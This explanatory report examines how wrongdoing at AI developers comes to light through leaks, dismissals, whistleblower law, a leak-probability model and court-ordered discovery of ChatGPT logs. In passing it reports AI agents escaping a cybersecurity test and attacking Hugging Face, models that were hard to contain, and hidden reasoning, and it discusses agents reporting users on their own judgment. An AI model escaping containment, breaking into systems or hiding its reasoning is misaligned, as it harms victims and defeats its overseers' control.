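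The same month, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had given its safety testers about a week to check GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024, and had sent out invitations to the launch party before they finished. A spokeswoman said that the company had not cut corners but that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team responsible for the tests conceded that the timetable had been tight and said OpenAI was rethinking its approach. The story came out only two months after the launch, perhaps because several people were angry about how it was handled.

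Warnings of this kind have looked more serious since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Months before, two employees had emailed executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The New York Times, which saw the emails, published the story in late September, and DT Next carries it in full as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company took such concerns seriously, had slowed some development and was strengthening security in its testing.

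The emails would have warned outsiders if they had leaked in the spring, but by September they were evidence about who was to blame. The delay may have been much longer than a few months, since five people told reporters that staff had been complaining to OpenAI's leaders about security since before ChatGPT came out. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* adds that the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. That was after the attack on Hugging Face and years after the first complaints.

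The clearest case based on internal documents concerns Meta. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published parts of an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. It allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children and to give false medical information. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages about children a mistake, and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the next day, and within weeks Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers.

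Horwitz had already shown part of this from outside. In April 2025, while at the Wall Street Journal, he and his colleagues held hundreds of test conversations with Meta's chatbots and got sexual role-play from some of them, even when the user's account belonged to a minor. Meta dismissed the tests as artificial. It could no longer do so after the rulebook came out, because the rulebook showed that people at Meta had decided to allow such conversations. Outsiders can discover what a chatbot will say by testing it patiently or with software that plays a teenager, but learning who had approved it required a leaked document.

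Only one of the twelve cases involved danger from a model's own conduct. In November 2026, Mills reported the hidden reasoning mentioned earlier. She also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models that were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to release such models. She published no logs or test results. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases.

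### Firings that outsiders cannot judge

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story about a month later, identified the product as an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, an accusation she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove that such a firing was retaliation.

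Around the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and within days they publicly challenged the company. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both sides. Balesni said a manager told him the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak had been the technical contact for the evaluation group METR while it investigated the Hugging Face attack, and he said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR. Wang said she was told she was fired for opening an executive's email. OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns.

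In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that Wang had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the email within minutes of accidentally clicking on it. They also denied leaking a story about new model designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. The denial is relevant because the firings grew out of a leak investigation, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Wiblin cites in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. If so, the company may have believed it had grounds for the firings that it could not easily publish, or it may have used the investigation as an excuse. The letter did get OpenAI to repeat its commitment to outside evaluators.

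A former xAI engineer made a similar claim in a lawsuit in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Claims like these depend on who decided to dismiss the person, when, and whether the company had tolerated the same conduct in other people, all of which is in the employer's files.

Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, the three firings in October may also affect the staff who remain. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation in which OpenAI let outsiders read internal records. Colleagues who now do that work have to guess how much contact with an outside evaluator is too much, and cautious employees will have less contact as a result.

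### Warnings that disclosed no event

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 reached far more people than any of these stories, though he disclosed less. He wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". The post had over 115 million views by the time he spoke to Axios. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity vested. That made it harder to argue that he was promoting the company, although he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that it would have to.

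The replies from people still at Anthropic were more informative. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports both statements. It also cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the risk of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. Hubinger's estimate was therefore not new, but it was unusual for a company's own head of alignment research to put it in writing.

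Coxon's post came two months after the Hugging Face attack, which may explain why it spread when similar warnings had not. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. President Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and the House of Representatives had one week left before its election break, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left in October and called for much stricter safeguards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Warnings like these can show the public that insiders are worried, but they included very few of the dates, documents or decisions that a court or committee would need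 in order to investigate.

### What outsiders found for themselves

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, while earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch added a line to its paper that day acknowledging OpenAI's support. In January 2025 a user of the online forum LessWrong pointed out that mathematicians who had written problems for the set had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch replied that its contract had stopped it from disclosing the funding until around the time of the o3 announcement, and that it should have pushed harder to be open. It also confirmed that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions and had verbally promised not to train on them.

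Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the promise. But readers in December thought the result came from an independent test, when OpenAI had paid for the test and held most of the answers. Epoch later set aside about fifty problems whose solutions it would not share with OpenAI.

Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, had a different weakness. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's score. Suppose a developer privately enters 27 equally good versions of a model, and luck scatters their scores around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure). On average, the highest score will be about 20 points too high. If the developer publishes only that version, its model climbs the ranking without being any better.

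Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, in the months before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. They collected a large sample of the site's contests and asked the unnamed models who had made them. Several of the researchers had an interest in the result because they worked for Cohere, which competes in the same ranking. The ranking's organisers disputed some of the figures and said any developer could test as many versions as it liked. They had already tightened their rules in April, after users noticed that the Llama 4 version near the top of the table was not the one Meta had released.

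Security researchers have exposed flaws in OpenAI's security. In July 2026 Hacktron told OpenAI that it had used an Anthropic AI model to help find a way into OpenAI's systems. The flaw could have let Hacktron's researchers read OpenAI employees' Slack messages. OpenAI's head of information security at first called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a flaw that exposed a user's whole ChatGPT history on a compromised device. OpenAI fixed it only after one of the foundation's analysts contacted friends at the company. DT Next reported both cases, along with OpenAI's response that it acts immediately on flaws that outsiders report.

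### Twelve cases by route

The table counts each case once, under the route by which the main facts became public. It combines the reports of ignored security warnings at OpenAI into one case, and the two security flaws into another. It leaves out the Right to Warn letter and the resignations of Coxon and Robinson, which revealed no specific wrongdoing, and the xAI lawsuit, whose claims are untested. It also leaves out a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately, because proposing a law is not misconduct. The draft leaked in autumn 2026, and Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it after Wiblin and others objected that it would weaken state regulation.

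| Route | Silencing or punishing staff | Weak safety or security | Misleading test results | Dangerous model behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters with internal documents | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Reporters with insiders' accounts only | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Staff speaking under their own names | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Researchers working from outside | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |

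One of the twelve cases concerns dangerous model behaviour, and it relies on unnamed people describing models nobody else can use. The AI agent break-ins of 2026 would add to that number, but they came to light differently, largely through a victim and the developers' own disclosures. Even then, companies largely decide for themselves when to report worrying behaviour, according to Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations*.

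Four cases depended on an internal document: OpenAI's exit agreements, its emails about testing, Meta's rulebook, and the contract clause that Kirsch posted himself. In three of these, the company changed the rule before publication or within about two weeks. Five other cases relied only on what people said, and the company's official reply did not admit fault in any of them. A document does not always lead to reform, but it prevents a company from flatly denying the claim.

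An AI tool could have helped to find three of the twelve cases without any insider, and Hacktron did use an AI tool. Software could easily repeat the tests on Chatbot Arena. A program that compares successive versions of published papers would have caught Epoch's new acknowledgement on the day it appeared, about a month before the row, but it could not have caught the funding any earlier because the contract kept it out of the public record. In the Meta case, automated conversations could have exposed the chatbots' behaviour but not the approval. AI is also suited to collating public material, which two watchdog groups did by hand in 2025 for *The OpenAI Files*, a dossier of legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts that Nolan described. But most of the contents of a dossier like that come from earlier exposures.

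None of these three cases was among the most serious. They concerned a benchmark's funding, a ranking and some software flaws, and all left traces that outsiders could reach. Hacktron's method also has a legal limit. A security firm may probe a company that invites reports of flaws, but a journalist who used the same flaws to read executives' messages would probably be committing a crime.

AI could do more for people who already work at AI developers. According to a court filing, an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of bugging a conference room had used the company's internal AI tool to find documents about executives' trips to Saudi Arabia. An employee gathering proof of misconduct could search the same way. Developers now have a strong reason to restrict such searches, and the tighter security that OpenAI's staff requested for years will probably also make leaks rarer.

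The delays in these cases range from days for the October firings to five years for the exit agreements. The cases are poor evidence of how companies compare. OpenAI may account for eight of the twelve because it behaved worse, or because it has more unhappy former employees and more reporters covering it. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that poor security was in some sense "an OpenAI-specific problem", then added that other developers were not much better. None of the twelve cases concerns a Chinese developer, but that doesn't show that Chinese developers have nothing to hide.

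## Why exposure depends on insiders, and how the law protects them

Insiders or internal documents supplied the main facts in nine of the twelve cases at AI developers since 2023. Whether the public learns of the next scandal will therefore depend a good deal on how many employees know about it and what they expect to happen to them if they talk.

### What happens to people who report

A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing to a superior, an authority or the public. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied how 30 well-known whistleblowers fared, to advise governments on setting up an office for AI whistleblowers. They drew the cases at random from two public lists, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span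 15 industries. The researchers spent one and a half to three hours per case on interviews and press reports. Many of their percentages are ranges because they could not settle every question for every case, and the lower figure counts only the cases they were sure about.

At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and about four in five of these were executives or mid-level staff. Employers retaliated against 57–67% of all the whistleblowers, most often by harassing them (27–37%) or unjustly dismissing them (20–30%). Four people received death threats. Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. The two OpenAI employees also reported internally, warning executives about poor monitoring, and their emails later reached the New York Times.

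At least two thirds of the 30 made a first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. The wrongdoing usually lasted longer. In the 19 cases where it was continuous and had a known end, the median duration was about three years. The average was seven, because two cases lasted 26 and 38 years.

Beri and Baker warn that they sampled only whistleblowers who succeeded. Their list leaves out people whose reports went nowhere and people who knew but kept quiet, so the 90% doesn't mean that insiders expose 90% of wrongdoing. When Dyck and colleagues started from corporate frauds instead of famous whistleblowers, employees accounted for only 17% of the discoveries made by someone other than the company. The three-year median is probably too short, since wrongdoing that nobody reports may still be going on. The retaliation figure could be too high, because reporters like stories about persecuted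 employees, or too low, because the sample excludes people whom threats silenced completely.

### How long a group can keep a secret

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a secret lasts when a given number of people know it. He wanted to show that conspiracies on the scale of a faked moon landing would soon fall apart. Suppose that N people know a secret, and that each has the same small probability p of giving it away in any year, on purpose or by accident. The probability that nobody does so in a year is (1 − p)^N, so the probability that somebody does is

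φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes then uses φ as the yearly rate at which leaks occur. The probability L that the secret has come out after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−tφ)

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that had come out. Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, the NSA's collection of internet communications, after about six years. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for about 25 years. At the FBI, the scientist Frederic Whitehurst spent years writing to his superiors about unsound forensic tests before the matter became public in 1998. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out, and calculated p from that. PRISM gave the lowest value, about 4 leaks per million people per year (4.09 × 10⁻⁶), and Tuskegee gave almost the same. The FBI case gave 245 per million, sixty times the PRISM figure.

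If 10,000 people know and each leaks at the lowest rate, the probability that none of them leaks in a year is (1 − 0.00000409)^10,000, or about 0.960, so φ is about 0.040. Over ten years tφ is 0.40, and L, the chance of exposure, is 1 − e^(−0.40), or 33%. If only 500 people know, φ falls to about 0.002, and the chance of exposure over ten years is 2%.

| People who know | Leaks per million people per year | Chance of exposure in 5 years | Chance in 10 years | Time to an even chance |
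|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | 18% | 33% | 17 years |
| 500 | 4 | 1% | 2% | 340 years |
| 10,000 | 245 | 99% | over 99.9% | 9 months |
| 500 | 245 | 44% | 68% | 6 years |

For 500 people, the formula's answer ranges from 2% to 68% depending on which scandal supplies the leak rate, so it can't predict how long any particular secret will last. In the comments on the journal's website, one reader objected that nobody could extrapolate a general rate from three values so far apart. The paper's editor replied, fairly, that three estimates were better than none.

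Grimes deliberately kept his estimate of the leak rate low by overcounting the people who knew. For PRISM he used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000. If only 1,000 of them had known, the same six years would imply about 123 leaks per million people per year, and a secret shared by 500 people would have a 45% chance of exposure within ten years instead of 2%. But all three of his cases are secrets that came out, and leaving out the best-kept ones pushes the estimate up. Grimes acknowledges this and thinks his overcounting more than makes up for it. That is plausible, but nobody can check it without a sample of secrets that never came out.

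He also assumes that people decide independently whether to speak. But people in a company watch each other, so a dismissal can discourage many colleagues at once, and a resignation can prompt others to speak, as Jacob Coxon's did at Anthropic. The formula also assumes that one leak is enough, but the NSA kept collecting phone records for years after USA Today first reported the practice.

The original formula works only if N stays constant. A reader with the username nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, noticed that when conspirators died off, Grimes's curves showed the chance of past exposure going down, as if dead patients could come back to life. About a month later Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced tφ with the rate added up over the whole period:

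L = 1 − e^(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds)

The correction doesn't change the results for a constant group, but it is useful for companies, where staff come and go. If a project always has 500 people and replaces 100 of them every year, 1,500 people know the secret after ten years, because those who leave still know it. At the lowest leak rate, the chance of exposure over the ten years is 4%, double the figure for a fixed group of 500. A lifelong ban on criticism, like the one in OpenAI's old exit agreements, keeps these former employees quiet.

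### When AI does the work

The model gives some support to the worry that if AI agents do most of the work, developers and government agencies will need fewer people, leaving fewer who could leak. At the lowest rate, shrinking a project from 10,000 people to 500 would cut its ten-year chance of exposure from 33% to 2%. Covert state misuse might change even more. The FBI needed agents in its field offices to write COINTELPRO's anonymous letters and spread its rumours. Software could now write the letters, and a handful of officials could run the whole programme.

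Grimes would probably agree with the argument's main premise, since he thinks conspiracies last mainly because few people take part. It is also easier to choose loyal people for a small group, pay them well and watch them.

But the chance of exposure also depends on how likely each person is to leak. At the FBI laboratory's leak rate, about 170 people are as likely to expose a secret as 10,000 people at the NSA's rate. So a company that cut 98% of its staff would be no safer from exposure if those who remained were as troubled as Whitehurst. At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and a small team supervising AI agents would see much more of the project than a junior engineer working on one piece of it. Nobody has measured whether automation makes the remaining staff more or less likely to speak out.

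Using AI agents makes it more likely that a record of wrongdoing exists, but it may also make the record harder to get. People can plan something illegal in conversation, but anyone who directs an AI agent has to write instructions, which the system may store along with every step the agent took. The developer controls those logs, though, and fewer people witness what happened. In the earlier invented calculation, the chance of exposure was 4%. If logging made a record certain but the loss of human witnesses cut the chance of obtaining it from 0.2 to 0.05, the chance of exposure would fall to 1.25%. It would rise instead if one of the remaining employees copied the logs, since a single leak could then reveal the entire operation.

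AI agents might also refuse to take part, or might report what they saw. Developers already train models to turn down many harmful requests, so a company that wanted help with a fraud might find its agents less willing than its staff. But whoever holds the weights can retrain the model until it complies, or use a different one. Refusals also happen inside the company, so outsiders learn about them only if a person tells them or someone forces the company to hand over the logs.

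Large numbers of agents don't raise the chance of exposure as much as large numbers of people would, because many agents are copies of one model. Suppose 1,000 agents work on a secret project and each has a one in a thousand chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 63%. If all the copies respond in the same way, the chance is 0.1%, the same as for one agent. Real agents see different things and act somewhat randomly, so the real chance is somewhere in between, but Grimes's assumption of independence fits them even worse than it fits people.

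Developers also have good reasons to stop agents from contacting regulators or reporters on their own. An agent can mistake an ordinary business record for evidence of a crime, and someone could trick it into leaking confidential files. An agent that acts against its user's wishes based on its own moral judgment is close to what developers mean by misaligned. Allowing agents to raise concerns only with a designated person avoids most of these problems. But if that person works for the company, the agent is in much the same position as an employee who has complained to a manager.

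None of this applies to a dangerous model that nobody has noticed. N is then zero, so the formula gives a zero chance of a leak however long the danger lasts. Automation could make this more common, because a company with fewer engineers has fewer people who might notice something odd by chance, as the Larkfield engineer did when he found the break-in.

### What existing law protects

American private employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid, and whistleblower statutes are among the laws that forbid some dismissals. There is no single federal whistleblower law. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if it breaks no law. Private employees generally have to report a kind of wrongdoing that a statute lists. Most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York is an exception,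 according to Sayidali and colleagues.

This leaves a gap for AI, because many of the things that worry insiders are legal. When OpenAI's testers got about a week to check GPT-4o, they could not cite a statute that set how long a test must last. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's agents escaping during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. If an employee had foreseen the escape and warned the government, it is unclear whether any law would have protected her. The Larkfield engineer might have stronger protection, because logging in to someone else's server without permission is normally a crime, but the company's lawyers could still argue that no person had intended the break-in.

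California's SB 53 was the first state law written specifically to protect whistleblowers at frontier AI developers. It forbids these companies to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

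SB 53's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would normally qualify, but the Larkfield engineer, who maintains software, probably would not, and neither would a contractor. SB 53 also does not protect anyone who goes to a newspaper, which is how most of the insiders' stories since 2023 came out.

Sayidali and colleagues criticise the law's threshold for danger. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, so an employee has to judge whether the danger is large enough before she knows whether the law protects her for reporting it. They overstate the point slightly, because an employee can report a breach of SB 53 without showing a danger of that size. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so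 departures from the framework can count as breaches. A covered employee with a complaint like the one Saunders and Kokotajlo made about GPT-4 in India would have stronger legal protection today, provided that the published framework included the procedure that was broken.

The European Union protects more people. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors, trainees, shareholders and job applicants as well as employees, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, opened an online channel for anonymous reports. The directive can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger.

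The EU directive still protects only reports about breaches of EU law, although it counts acts that defeat a rule's purpose while keeping to its letter. A bigger problem is that most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco could send a report to Brussels, but European employment rules would do little to help her if her American employer then dismissed her.

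### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would apply the whistleblower standard for federal employees to private AI companies, so a worker could report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security without identifying a broken law. Courts have interpreted "substantial and specific danger" for decades without requiring a catastrophe. The worker would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was real.

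Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes two kinds of report that the bill covers. An "AI security vulnerability" is a weakness that could let someone steal or hack AI technology, or let a foreign power acquire it. The flaw that let a hacker into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 would probably qualify. An "AI violation" includes breaches of federal laws on AI and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. The bill could therefore protect an employee who reported that her managers had ignored her warning about such a danger.

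The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force retaliation disputes into private arbitration, where the evidence usually stays out of public view. Retaliation cases may be hard to win, however. A statute would give someone like the safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 the right to sue and to demand the company's files, but she would still have to persuade a court about her managers' motives.

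In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill in the Senate by unanimous consent. Any single senator can block that procedure, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains in reporting on a different bill. On 5 November Legal 500 described Grassley's bill as still pending, so the attempt evidently failed.

Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, had opened a second route in June by offering nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as one it has to pass. But the two parties were still arguing over defence spending and military action against Iran in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that members of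 both parties were also trying to add chip export controls to the bill.

Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The Democrats will then hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The whistleblower bill has sponsors in both parties, which improves its chances. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new majority will press for laws on frontier model safety, but describes their scope and timing as uncertain while a Republican is president.

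### Paying for tips and reading them

Protection from retaliation at best restores what a whistleblower has lost. The Securities and Exchange Commission also gives people whose tips lead to a penalty 10% to 30% of the money. Beri and Baker recommend a similar scheme for AI, perhaps with a larger share, because AI researchers' high pay can make speaking out unusually expensive. At least 27% of the whistleblowers they studied had some financial motive, although only four had used a procedure that could have paid them.

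This kind of reward is a share of a penalty, so it offers nothing to someone who reports a danger that is still legal. Penalties under the new AI laws are also small. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, and 30% of that is $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo risked.

Someone also has to read the tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips and complaints in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. Critics of its programme, cited by Beri and Baker, estimate that 30 to 50 staff sift the tips, or about 500 to 830 tips each. AI could group reports about the same company, compare them with public filings and pick out the few that contain dates and documents. In at least 40% of Beri and Baker's cases, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on the report, so faster reading might also encourage more people to come forward. But AI also lets anyone produce convincing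 false tips in bulk, and an office that used it to screen tips would need people to check the ones it rejected.

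## What courts can make AI developers hand over

A court can force a company to hand over records that none of its employees will leak. The best-documented example involving an AI developer is a copyright case in New York. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles without permission to train the models behind ChatGPT. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a panel of judges later combined the suit with others by newspapers and by authors, including John Grisham and Sarah Silverman. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a rule in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission, especially when the copier makes something new that does not replace the original. A plaintiff who suspected a developer of hiding a dangerous model would have to go through the same procedure, although this case is not about safety.

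### The claim and the request

To get an AI developer's records, a plaintiff first needs a claim that the judge will not dismiss. Two news websites, Raw Story and AlterNet, sued OpenAI for allegedly removing copyright information from their articles. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a judge dismissed their claims in November 2024 because they had not shown any specific harm. The dismissal left them with no right to the company's records.

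The Times's main claims survived, so the case moved on to discovery. Under the federal rules, a party can demand records that are relevant to any party's claim or defence, as long as the demand is proportionate. A judge decides whether it is by weighing how much is at stake, which side has the information, and the burden and expense of handing it over. A magistrate judge, who assists the district judge in charge of the case, usually settles these disputes. In New York this was Ona Wang, and OpenAI could challenge her rulings before the district judge, Sidney Stein.

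In May 2024 the newspapers asked OpenAI for ChatGPT logs related to their articles. OpenAI replied that it could not readily search them. It compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage, where only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. OpenAI (2025) told the court that it would have to decompress and process billions of conversations to find every one that mentioned the New York Times. The court could order OpenAI to produce the records, but searching them all would have been unreasonably expensive, so the two sides agreed to use a sample.

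### How 120 million logs became 20 million

OpenAI and the newspapers then argued for months about the size of the sample. In May 2025 the newspapers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered up to 20 million in June, and in July the newspapers asked Wang to order 120 million. By August they had accepted 20 million but kept the right to ask for more.

OpenAI had defended its smaller samples with Cochran's formula, a standard way to work out how many items to draw:

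n = z²p(1 − p) / e²

Here p is the share of conversations expected to contain what the researcher is looking for, e is the error she will accept, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The newspapers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations related to their articles. To measure a share that small to within a tenth of its value, a researcher needs about 38 million conversations at the lower estimate and 6.4 million at the higher one. A sample of 20 million falls between the two and should contain 200 to 1,200 relevant conversations, compared with 1,200 to 7,200 in a sample of 120 million. The smaller sample was big enough to estimate roughly how often ChatGPT reproduced the newspapers' work, but it would give their lawyers fewer examples.

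*OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) describes the sample of 20 million logs as 0.5% of those OpenAI had stored, which implies a total of 4 billion. The same article also mentions tens of billions of logs, the figure the judges used, which would make the sample about 0.1% of the total at most. One figure may count whole conversations and the other single exchanges, but the judges' number is safer to rely on.

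OpenAI gave the newspapers a list of conversations with details such as their dates. The newspapers chose nearly 20 million from it, which made it hard for OpenAI to leave out embarrassing ones. OpenAI then spent about two and a half months decompressing the sample and removing names, contact details and other identifying information.

### Why the judges rejected a keyword search

In October 2025 the newspapers asked for the whole sample, but OpenAI offered to search it and hand over only the conversations that contained agreed keywords or passages copied from the newspapers' articles. For everything else it would use classifiers, which are programs that sort conversations by type, so the newspapers could learn how people used ChatGPT without reading what they wrote. The newspapers said OpenAI was going back on an agreement to produce all 20 million conversations, but OpenAI denied making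 such an agreement.

OpenAI's privacy argument was serious. The newspapers estimated that at least 99.994% of the conversations had nothing to do with their articles, and the people who wrote them were not part of the lawsuit and could not object. Even with names removed, a conversation can still describe someone's illness, finances or immigration problems. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one user from her searches. Even under a protective order, the other side's lawyers would be able to read the conversations. OpenAI (2025) argued in a letter to Wang that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages on those terms. It also pointed out that she had refused to make the Times hand over its staff's AI chats, which the newspaper had said would expose its journalism.

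Magistrate Judge Wang, in her *Order* of 7 November 2025, told OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why removing identifying details and the protective order were not enough to protect its users. She also cited a California case where a judge had ordered Anthropic to give music publishers an entire sample of 5 million records. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had offered to hand over its sample, and that each of those records was a single question and answer, while OpenAI's were entire conversations. It compared the difference to listening to a whole conversation instead of five seconds of one, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

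Wang gave fuller reasons on 3 December, when she refused to reconsider. Conversations that reproduced the newspapers' articles could help prove copying. The other conversations were relevant because OpenAI's defence relied partly on the claim that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to the newspapers. The newspapers could test that claim only by seeing what people used it for.

National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) gives another reason to distrust the company's offer. The side that runs the search controls the software and decides what counts as a match, so the other side cannot check whether anything is missing or test a different theory. A keyword search also finds only what somebody thought to look for. In the invented Larkfield case, a search of the logs for words like "hack" would probably have missed a login that looked normal.

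On 5 January 2026 Judge Stein upheld Wang's orders, which he could overturn only if they were clearly wrong or contrary to law. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. Stein relied on the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details and the protective order. OpenAI had argued that Wang should have chosen its less intrusive method, but he found no authority requiring her to choose the least burdensome one. OpenAI's strongest precedent was an insider-trading case in which an appeals court blocked an order to release thousands of wiretapped calls because the judge had not first checked which were relevant. Stein distinguished it because the government had recorded those calls secretly and perhaps illegally,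 whereas ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given OpenAI their words.

His ruling allows judges to order a complete sample but does not require them to. In 2021 another judge in the same court let the weight-loss company Noom use search terms to select which customer chats to hand over. Wang thought OpenAI's case was different because its defence made every kind of chat relevant. A developer accused of ignoring one dangerous conversation might not need such a defence, so its opponents might get only a filtered set.

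### Who reads the logs, and what they found

OpenAI says it has complied with the order, under access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing conversations that are not directly relevant. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) states that the newspaper's outside lawyers and their technical consultants would have access to the conversations, but its reporters would not. If one of those lawyers noticed a chat in which ChatGPT had helped somebody plan a crime, the protective order would stop her from passing it to the Times newsroom.

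The sample covers ordinary users from December 2022 to November 2024. Anderson Kill, a law firm, notes that the sample leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and those of large businesses. It also excludes chats from customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models. A government agency that used ChatGPT through a contract of that kind would not appear in the sample.

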